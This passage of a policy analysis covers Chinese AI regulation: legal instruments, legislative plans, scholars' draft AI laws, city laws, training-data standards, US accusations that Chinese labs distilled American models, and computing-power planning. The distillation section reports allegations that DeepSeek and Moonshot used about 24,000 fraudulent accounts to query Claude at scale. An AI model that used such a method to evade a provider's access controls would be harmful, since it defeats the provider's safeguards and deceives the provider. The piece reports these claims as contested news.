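Ministries work faster on their own. The Interim Measures went from public draft to final text in three months. However, a ministry has little power to punish companies under its own rules. In 2021 the State Council capped the fines that a departmental rule can create at 100,000 yuan in most cases, which is also the highest fine in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Departmental rules also carry less weight in court. Zeng Lin (曾琳), a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily (检察日报) that judges can use the Interim Measures to explain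 how much care a company owed, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone infringed it (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026).

Mandatory national standards follow a separate procedure. A ministry organises the drafting of a standard in its own field, and the State Council, or an agency it authorises, approves the text. Once the standard is in force, companies may not provide products or services that fail to meet it. The law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, national security and the safety of people and property, and dangerous AI capabilities would probably qualify.

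Recommended standards are much more common. The Standardization Administration commissioned 299 of them in its fifth batch of 2026 alone, 264 new and 35 revised (国家标准委, 2026). A few dozen lifecycle standards would add little to that workload.

The table gives a recent example of each form. The times run from the first reading or public draft to the final text, so they exclude the months or years of earlier drafting.

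| Form | Who issues it | Recent example | What it can do to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law, 10 months | Require a licence, impose very large fines |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security, nearly 3 years | Require a licence, impose large fines |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | Interim Measures, 3 months | Impose duties and small fines, but no new licence |
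| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council or an agency it authorises | Labelling of AI-generated content, about 6 months | Keep a product or service off the market |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Safety of generative AI services, 11 months | Nothing directly, unless a rule or regulator relies on it |

Ethical guidelines have no fixed place in this order. They become binding only when a ministry builds them into a procedure, for example by requiring companies to submit projects to an ethics committee. Ministries have already issued trial measures on ethics reviews for AI, which are an obvious starting point for the ethical guidelines Wang promised.

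The NDRC can issue departmental rules alone. The first rules in its 2026 plan cover bidding, civil air defence projects, grain and oil storage, and electricity accidents, according to GMT8 Press' *The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) releases the work plan* (2026). Those are its traditional subjects, so it is more likely to regulate AI through joint rules, as it did in 2023, than through rules of its own.

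Regulators could make the lifecycle rules binding most quickly by putting the technical detail in recommended standards and using a departmental rule or the existing filing procedure to require companies to meet them. Requiring companies to get approval before training a large model would need a statute or a State Council regulation.

### The AI law in the legislative plans

The State Council publishes an annual plan of the bills it intends to draft. In June 2023 and again in May 2024, it listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. In May 2025 it left the bill out and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones. That October the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add the article on AI.

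AI legislation regained some official attention in 2026. During the legislature's annual session in March, Justice Minister He Rong (贺荣) said the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields, according to Caixin's report on Wang's November answer. On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year. Chen Lei (陈磊) quoted both plans in the Legal Daily article *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

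In its May plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" and to improve legislation to *baozhang* (secure or guarantee) the common factors of AI and regulate key application scenarios. In November, Wang restated this policy on legislation, by then almost six months old, in a sentence with the same structure and much of the same vocabulary. He added "basic" before "comprehensive", shortened the list of common factors, and ended with lifecycle standards and ethical guidelines, which are not in the May passage.

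The items he left out of the list matter to the dispute over what *baozhang* means. In May the common factors also included property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. A government can supply developers with data and computing power, but it can hardly supply cybersecurity in the same way, so the verb must partly mean "protect". "Supply" is still the more natural reading for computing power, but legislation under this heading could include some security duties for companies such as Alibaba that run data centres.

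The Standing Committee was more cautious than the State Council. Its leaders approved its 2026 plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it on 20 April (全国人大常委会, 2026). GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws* (2026) reported that Huang Wei, a deputy director of the committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, told reporters in May that the year's schedule had 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI legislation is instead a reserve item. The responsible bodies are to press ahead with research and drafting, and the committee is to arrange a review "as circumstances allow".

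The Chinese phrase, *shiqing*, means roughly "depending on the situation". It sets no deadline and makes the review depend on conditions that the plan does not define. Someone first has to finish a draft and submit it. The committee's leaders then have to decide that it is ready, and they may consider disagreements between ministries or how fast the technology is changing. If 2026 ends without a bill, nobody will have broken a commitment, and the committee can put the same item in its plan for 2027. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) singled out bills from the committee's agenda on subjects such as road traffic, teachers, healthcare security and childcare.

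The NDRC has since sounded more committed than the legislature. On 31 July its spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up the legislative process for the "AI law" (*rengong zhineng fa*), according to Securities Times (证券时报) in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The State Council had dropped that title from its plan in 2025. On 3 November Wang returned to the broader word "legislation". The difference may be accidental, since both men were speaking for the same commission, but it is a reason not to assume that officials have settled on a single statute.

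No official bill had appeared by then. If the State Council submitted one in early 2027, and the legislature moved as quickly as it did on the personal information and cybersecurity laws, the bill would pass between late 2027 and mid-2028 and take effect some months later. For the next year or more, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are far more likely to face new standards and departmental rules than a new statute.

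### Three drafts by scholars

Legal scholars have drafted several complete AI laws. None is an official bill, and legislators do not have to consider them, but they show which ideas are circulating among the people ministries consult. The three main drafts differ most in how they identify the developers who need the strictest supervision.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body that advises the government, published the earliest of the three drafts. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the August 2023 version. The team proposed a negative list, on which the government would name the riskiest AI products and services. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a licence, and anything else would need only a filing. The draft is potentially the harshest of the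 three, since a developer without a licence would have to stop work, but its effect depends on what officials later put on the list. All three companies would need licences for their main products if the list included general-purpose models, though the licensing rule might barely affect them if it covered only specialised uses.

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun (杨建军) of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law worked with other scholars on a second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), which AGORA dates to 16 March 2024. The draft reserves the closest supervision for "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, number of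 parameters or scale of use. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably fall into the last group, since each company has a very large one. The draft is more favourable to developers in other respects. It would allow them to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and it specifies when a developer, a provider or a user is liable for misuse.

The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, whose law school and three institutes launched it on 24 September 2026. The drafters spent about half a year on it and cut it from 174 articles to 99. They visited more than 20 AI companies in the city, as well as leading internet firms, and exchanged views with ministries, according to Red Star News (红星新闻) in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026).

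Sun Xiaoxia (孙笑侠), who heads one of the institutes, told Red Star News that the danger lies less in how powerful a system is than in a mismatch between the system and its task. The draft therefore rates three things:

- Capability, in four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously. The rating depends on matters such as which tools the system may use and how long it can run without a break.
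- Cognitive maturity, also in four levels. This is a measure of reliability, and includes accuracy, the ability to recognise abnormal inputs and whether a human can take over.
- The task, in three levels of impact, judged by how serious and how reversible the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

An assessor would compare the ratings. Sun's example is medical imaging, where AI can analyse scans very quickly but reasons poorly about some difficult diseases. Such a system may be suited to sorting routine scans but would be a mismatch for diagnosing a rare illness on its own. In Sun's view, the owner of a system that does badly can move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

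The draft presumes that a task has a high impact if it concerns health, personal liberty, major property, education, employment, the courts or public safety, or if it could significantly affect large numbers of people. Alibaba would therefore have to prove more about an AI agent that spends customers' money than about a version of Qwen that helps them write letters, even if both ran on the same model. DeepSeek and Moonshot would avoid the strictest treatment as long as their chatbots gave low-stakes help, unless the regulator decided that a service with so many users has a high impact whatever people ask it. Some uses of AI would be illegal whatever their level of impact.

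Unlike Wang in November, Sun also divides the life cycle into six stages: research and development, testing, deployment, operation, iteration and retirement. The assessment would apply to a specific version in a specific setting, and the company would have to repeat it when the system or its task changed. This would settle what a developer must do when it replaces the model behind a chatbot, which the present filing rules leave open. Including research and development would also bring research back under supervision, three years after officials removed it from the Interim Measures.

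| Draft | Who would face the strictest rules | Likely position of the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 2023 | Developers and providers of anything on the negative list | Unclear until officials write the list |
| Zhang, Yang and others, 2024 | Developers and providers of "critical AI", including very large models | All three probably covered |
| Zhejiang University, 2026 | Those who give a system a high-impact task that it cannot handle reliably | Depends on each product, with Alibaba most exposed |

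An advantage of the 2024 draft is that size is easy to measure. The Zhejiang approach tracks the actual danger more closely but would be much harder to apply. Sun acknowledged that the drafters still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the result would affect liability for harm. Regulators would also have to consider 48 possible combinations, from scales of four, four and three levels. The theory also has a gap, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous because of that ability, even if it is perfectly reliable.

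The principle also has a political purpose. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on the principle published in June in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century (二十一世紀), warned against demands for early, strict and across-the-board regulation driven by anxiety about risk. The draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Wang's promise that departments would recognise each other's regulatory results addresses the same complaints.

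### What cities and courts have already tried

Local legislatures have moved ahead of the national one. Shenzhen passed the first city law on AI, the *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), on 30 August 2022, and it took effect that November. Shanghai passed its own the same year. Both cities mainly wanted to build up an industry, but they also divided applications by risk. High-risk applications need an assessment beforehand, while lower-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and supervision afterwards.

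A second wave of local AI legislation began in 2026. *AI立法地方探路* (张舒宁, 张璇, 李晓玲, 2026), an article in the state magazine Liaowang, surveys it. By mid-October, draft laws in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had consulted the public and expected a first reading soon. All the drafts keep "promotion" in their titles, but they cover safety more than the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws did. Most of the safety provisions collect existing national requirements, such as algorithm filing, safety assessment and content labels, but some go further. The Jiangsu draft, for example, would let a person affected by an algorithm's decision in medicine, finance or the courts demand an explanation that is easy to understand.

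Hangzhou's draft matters most here because DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters in the city. The city's development and reform commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, wrote the draft, and the consultation ran until 27 August. Huang Jiahuan (黄家欢, 2026) described it in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* as the first draft in the country with a separate chapter on open source, covering licences, compliance certification and a possible foundation. The city would also give AI firms more room to use copyrighted training data and expand the supply of computing power.

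Liaowang reports that a company providing an algorithm would have to assess whether it is fair and explainable, and tell users how it works and what its limits are. Providers of generative AI would need technical measures against illegal content and a procedure for emergencies, both of which national rules already require. Employers could not use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Companies with a new technology of uncertain risk could try it out within set limits, as in a regulatory sandbox.

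If Hangzhou's commission shares the NDRC's outlook, the draft hints that the planners want lifecycle rules that leave companies room to grow. But this is weak evidence, because the commission answers to a city government that wants to keep DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou. The practical effect will also depend on enforcement. When Shenzhen's legislature reviewed how its own law was working, it found the authorities had been better at announcing uses for AI than at putting them into practice.

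A Hangzhou law would do little for Moonshot, which is in Beijing, a city Liaowang's survey does not mention. A city also cannot rewrite the Copyright Law or decide who is liable when a model causes harm in another province, even though people all over China use models from Hangzhou. The experts and local officials Liaowang interviewed wanted national laws on liability, citizens' rights and matters that cross regional borders.

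The courts have begun to fill some of these gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on disputes involving AI, including face-swapping, false chatbot answers, driver assistance and model training. Shen Weixing (申卫星), who directs an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained it for CCTV News (央视新闻) in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Liability for infringement depends on fault, so a developer that did nothing wrong does not have to pay. Shen said the most contentious point in the drafting was the fear that rules would hold back the industry.

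An opinion of this kind guides judges but ranks below the court's formal judicial interpretations, and a statute could replace its rules. Until one does, the opinion may give the lifecycle standards some force they would otherwise lack. A judge deciding whether DeepSeek was at fault needs to know what a careful developer does, and a national standard, even a recommended one, is an obvious place to look. Following the standard would therefore help DeepSeek's defence, and the company would find it hard to explain why it had ignored it.

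### One law or separate rules first

In 2024 the editors of a Chinese university journal wrote that most scholars had come to favour faster legislation on AI, but that the law's aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute. They were introducing *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a forum in which Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (杨建军, 张凌寒, 周辉, 2024) debated the subject. Two years later there is less agreement even on whether to legislate faster.

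Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants rules for particular fields first and a comprehensive law later, when conditions allow. Zhi told Legal Daily that such rules have worked well against problems like the misuse of facial recognition. AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a factory, so a law covering both could end up as a list of empty principles. Meanwhile, legislators would learn what works from court cases and local laws.

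The Cybersecurity Law supports this caution, since the legislature passed it in 2016 and did not amend it until 2025. An AI statute that changed as slowly could be obsolete within a year or two, whereas the CAC can replace a departmental rule in months. But Zhi's conditions for a national law are very general. Zhi says legislators should understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules are working. All of this keeps changing, so a government that preferred to wait could always say the conditions had not been met.

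In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin (戴昕), a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, focused more on what the law should contain. Dai said it should set a framework specifying which social values and interests the whole industry must take seriously, who decides each question, and by what procedure. Such a law might pass sooner because it would leave most of the technical arguments to ministries. For the same reason, it would give Moonshot very little guidance on which tests to run on its next model.

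Those who want a statute sooner point to problems with the current rules. Wang Yi (王怡), also at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that scattered rules lack a common purpose, leaving some risks without a regulator and making companies answer to several regulators for others. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law whose purpose is to build public trust. Li Shiliang (李世亮), a deputy to the National People's Congress who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Procuratorate Daily that comprehensive legislation is necessary in the long run, though Li too would proceed steadily.

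The double filing for chatbots and the exemption for in-house models bear out Wang Yi's complaint. A departmental rule could address both, but the CAC has already backed down once over research. A statute would be more likely to survive the companies' objections, and it could impose serious fines for violations.

Some scholars reject the choice between a single code and scattered rules. Li Xueyao (李学尧) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Procuratorate Daily that China should mostly keep amending its existing laws as problems appear. Liu Yanhong (刘艳红) of the China University of Political Science and Law thinks that a single code would not suit such a fast-moving industry and that scattered rules cannot control its risks systematically. Liu proposes a coordinated model between the two, with supervision graded by risk. These disputes reflect the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology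 is easy to control early on, when its dangers are hard to foresee, but hard to control by the time they are clear.

The government has so far declined to choose between a comprehensive law and separate rules, and promised in May and again in November to speed up both. The two camps also differ less on substance than on timing. Zhi wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move to a higher legal level at a suitable moment. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, obscures this point by calling the present rules "administrative regulations", a term for rules issued by the State Council. They are departmental rules, which rank one level lower. Raising them would give the CAC's pre-launch approval of chatbots a firm legal basis.

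## Training data

The Interim Measures already impose training-data duties on any company that runs a public chatbot in China. Two recommended national standards, both in effect since 1 November 2025, set out how a company can show that its data complies. The planned rules may therefore add few new tests for training data. They could have more effect by making the existing tests mandatory and extending them to models that the public never uses. The standards cannot settle whether developers may train on copyrighted work or who has the right to sell data, so those questions need new legislation.

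### What a company has to show

DeepSeek and Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, joined Alibaba's cloud subsidiary in drafting the main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, according to CSET's translation. Moonshot is not on the list of drafters. The evidence a company needs depends on where it got the data:

| Origin of the data | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Open-source dataset | Compliance with the licence, or separate authorisation |
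| Material it collected or produced itself | Collection records, and nothing that others have expressly barred from collection |
| Commercial purchase | A valid contract, plus the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety |
| What users type into the service | A record of their authorisation, and an easy way for them to opt out |

An assessor draws at least 1,000 items from the data the company collected itself and looks for records such as timestamps. The assessor also checks 100 items for barred material, such as pages from websites that prohibit automated crawling, and a single barred item results in failure.

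The written test for personal information is equally strict. The assessor searches at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, and the developer must have the person's consent or another legal ground for every item that contains personal information. Sensitive information, such as face data, needs separate consent. Developers cannot ask everyone whose name appears on the web, so in practice they need another ground. The most useful is the Personal Information Protection Law's provision allowing reasonable use of information people have already made public. The law does not specify whether training a commercial model counts as reasonable use.

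Police have enforced some of these duties. In September 2025 they found that a training data supplier had handled face data without first assessing the effect on people's privacy, Procuratorate Daily reported. They penalised the company and ordered it to correct the problem. The CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign also covered training data management, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

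The second standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), adds rules on tracing data. A developer must label each batch and keep the web address of each sample taken from a website. If it uses foreign data, it must mix in a reasonable proportion of Chinese data in the same batch. Each source must also supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Taken literally, this would limit a developer to 100 sources of Chinese text, but a web crawl draws on millions of sites, so developers presumably count the whole crawl as one source.

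### The sampling test in numbers

GB/T 45654-2025 also limits how much "illegal and unhealthy" information the data may contain. The term covers 29 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, sex discrimination, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. A pirated novel therefore counts against a website just as a call for revolution does. The company works through four steps:

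1. It samples a source before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is bad, it may not collect the data.
2. It samples the data again after collection. If more than 5 percent is bad, it may not train on data from that source.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keyword lists, classification models or human spot checks.
4. It tests the result separately for text, images, audio and video. People check at least 4,000 random items of each kind, of which 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, of which 98 percent must be clean.

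Suppose Moonshot wants to use posts from an online forum and samples 1,000 of them. It may use the forum if at most 50 of the posts (5 percent) are bad, but must drop it if 51 or more are.

The standard sets no minimum sample size for this decision, so a company that badly wants a source has a reason to sample as little as possible. If 7 percent of the forum's posts are bad, the forum would pass less than 1 percent of the time with a random sample of 1,000 posts, but about 29 percent of the time with a sample of 100.

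Suppose Moonshot has gathered 100 million text items from many such sources. Its reviewers read 4,000 of them, and the dataset fails if they find more than 160 bad ones. The software has to scan at least 10 million items and may flag up to 200,000 of those. If every source had only just passed, with 5 percent bad items, the reviewers would expect to find about 200, so filtering would have to remove roughly a fifth of the bad material before the review.

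A dataset that passes could still contain more than a million bad items. That may be tolerable for insults or pornography, since the company can train the model further and filter its answers. Percentages are a poor guide to rarer dangers, because a few hundred documents on making a pathogen would barely change the percentage. None of the 29 categories specifically names instructions for building weapons or breaking into computers. A lifecycle standard concerned with severe accidents would need separate limits for such material.

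### Copyright and the right to trade data

In its introduction to the standard, CSET describes procedures for keeping copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The standard itself is looser. It requires a company to have a policy on intellectual property, a person in charge of it and a channel for complaints, and not to infringe other people's rights. It does not settle the disputed question of whether training without permission infringes those rights.

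The Copyright Law has no provision on AI training, as the lawyer Zeng Lin pointed out to Procuratorate Daily. It lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study and limited copying for teaching or research. Commercial training on millions of books is hard to fit under any of these uses. The last item on the list covers other uses allowed by laws or administrative regulations, so the legislature or the State Council could add AI training. The NDRC and the CAC could not add it through a departmental rule, even a joint one, but they could require developers to keep a list of the works they use. Some publishers forbid the use of their books for AI training in a notice on the copyright page.

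A broad copyright exception, like the one in the 2024 scholars' draft, would help DeepSeek and Moonshot more than Alibaba, which can better afford licences. Alibaba also owns the video site Youku, so it has an interest in protecting copyright.

Chinese courts may not have settled whether developers can legally copy works to train AI models. Legal 500 describes a case about Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, in which the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform can share liability for infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. In Changsha, a district court ruled that a platform storing infringing AI-generated video clips on its own servers could not escape responsibility by calling itself a technical service provider. Both rulings concern what a platform hosts or helps people make, so they don't establish whether copying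 for training is legal. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 does cover model training, and under it, good records of where data came from should help a developer show that it was not at fault.

Ownership of data is even less settled. The Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws, and no statute defines who owns it. A 2022 policy document distinguishes rights to hold data, use it and market products made from it, but such a document cannot give a buyer secure title. If DeepSeek bought a collection of customer service conversations, it could obtain the contract and commitments that the standard requires and still not know whether the seller had any right to sell what customers wrote. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that this is where the law has the most serious gaps and holds the industry back most. He wants rules on lawful training, ownership, trading and revenue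 sharing.

The NDRC has more direct influence over training data than over chatbots because it oversees the National Data Administration, which is responsible for developing the data market. Clearer rules on data trading would help DeepSeek and Moonshot as buyers, while Alibaba could be both a buyer and a seller.

### Where the three companies get their data

The Personal Information Protection Law reduces the large advantage that Alibaba appears to have from its shopping sites, its cloud business and its link to Ant, which runs the payment app Alipay. Shoppers provide their details to buy things, so using those details to train Qwen would generally require fresh consent or another legal ground. Ant is a separate company, and it would need people's separate consent to give Alibaba their payment records, which also contain sensitive financial information. Alibaba processes personal information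 on behalf of its cloud customers and may use it only as they have agreed. It can use product descriptions and properly anonymised records much more freely.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable shopping or payment business and depend more on public, licensed and synthetic (model-generated) data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company wrote that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. The use of e-books makes the copyright question a practical one for DeepSeek. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, some of which it had reworded with a model. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages for Qwen3, including text extracted from documents and synthetic material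 from earlier Qwen models.

These reports from 2024 and 2025 describe older models. They give totals and broad types of data but do not list individual websites or books. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the sources were lawful, and only inspectors can demand an explanation. A lifecycle rule requiring a public list of sources would be a considerable change for all three companies.

### Accusations of copying American models

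American developers accuse all three companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate in itself. The American developers object to competitors distilling their models without permission.

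In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to American lawmakers (Reuters, *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. It made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter in June. Alibaba had not responded to the letter when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered it (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). In September, Anthropic published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

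| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million from May to July |

DeepSeek and Moonshot had not answered the February accusation when TechInformed reported on it. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

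Xia's point is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable, but Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time. It could also have used Opus, a different line of Claude models that had been available for longer and is the main subject of Anthropic's September accusation.

Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected in July that there was no evidence for the claims. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's models, according to *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* (The Next Web). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*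 (Ruberry, 2026).

The September figures come from the records of Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports American export controls on chips. Its account is detailed, though, describing the methods used and naming the Qwen versions it believes benefited. The number of exchanges still does not show how much any model improved.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations against the companies baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it.

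### Whether Chinese data rules reach distillation

Chinese standards treat distillation as an ordinary data source that must be documented. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's data standard, a developer that collects answers from an AI service for fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model to particular tasks) must record the provider, the model version and the date. The developer should also check "knowledge distillation data" for content that conflicts with human values, but this is optional. If Alibaba did train Qwen on Claude's answers, complete records would name Claude. Inspectors could ask to see those records, but Anthropic and the public could not.

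The ban on collecting data that others have expressly barred might go further, since Anthropic forbids this use and does not offer Claude in China. However, the examples in GB/T 45654-2025 are technical barriers and people who refuse to share their personal information, so it is unclear whether a foreign company's terms of service count. A regulator could count them, but would then be enforcing an American company's terms against Chinese companies that the Ministry of Commerce has publicly defended.

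Anthropic has a weak claim under copyright law. Courts in Suzhou and Shanghai have refused to protect AI-generated images that involved too little human creativity, according to Legal 500, and a court could refuse to protect answers that Claude writes on its own for the same reason. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, fits the alleged conduct better because it forbids businesses to use fraud or evade technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. But Anthropic would have to persuade a Chinese court that Claude's answers are its data and that the copying disrupted competition in China, where it does not sell Claude.

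The companies' clearest legal risk under Chinese law comes from Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Anthropic does not accuse Alibaba of this. Chinese law generally requires companies to tell people and obtain their separate consent before sending their personal information to another company abroad. According to Anthropic, the requests that Moonshot passed on included surveillance data from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, and working passwords from major Chinese companies. If that is true, Chinese regulators have reason to investigate, whatever they think of distillation.

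## Computing power

The NDRC has much more influence over computing power than over training data, because it plans where China builds data centres and oversees reviews of how much energy they use. When Wang promised legislation on computing power in November, he could have meant any of three things. A law could secure the supply, for instance by giving developers better access to chips and electricity. It could decide where data centres go and which chips they use. Or it could impose stricter safety duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of computation to train a model.

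Official statements best support a law on supply. Wang's wording somewhat favors this reading, and the NDRC uses the same verb, *baozhang*, when it promises infrastructure projects money, land and environmental approvals, as it did at a press conference in May (Xu 2026, *NDRC*, People's Daily Online). Officials have also said plainly that they want to direct construction, but they presented this as planning work, much of which needs no new law. A threshold has the least support, because Wang did not mention one and the closest official proposal, from 2024, gives no number.

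### The national computing network

In February 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies finished approving eight regions, including Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, as data centre hubs under a plan known as "East Data, West Computing". The aim is to move work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training a model, from crowded eastern cities to places with cheaper land and plenty of wind and solar power. In December 2023 the NDRC added a target for the hubs to provide at least 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025.

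The computing network is now one of the "Six Networks" that the government wants to expand between 2026 and 2030, along with those for water, electricity, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the network would attract 4 trillion yuan (589 billion US dollars) of new direct investment over the five years, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang attributed this forecast to unnamed "relevant institutions", according to National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). Xinhua's English report omits the attribution.

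The forecast averages 800 billion yuan a year, or about 118 billion dollars. Five large technology companies together spent more than 400 billion dollars in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That total includes spending unrelated to AI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why Chinese planners still worry about having too little computing power.

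China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, Jiang said, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He warned against everyone rushing to build at once (*yihong er shang*) and called for coordinated, orderly construction. The state broadcaster CCTV (央视), in *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), counted more than 150 data centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of the year. In August, Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing deals worth 136.1 billion yuan in total.

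The NDRC can already act on the warning because it and its local counterparts run the energy reviews that companies must pass before they start building projects with high energy use. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use almost 9 terawatt-hours, so nobody could build one without these agencies' approval. A new law could give data centre owners duties that a planning agency cannot easily impose by itself, such as reserving capacity for small developers or connecting their machines to a shared national system. Either duty would help some companies secure computing power at the expense of others.

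### American and Chinese controls on chips

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It has relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications case by case.

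In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China let in the first H200s for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

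Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Around 600,000 H200s, which Washington had been willing to license, were by then in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

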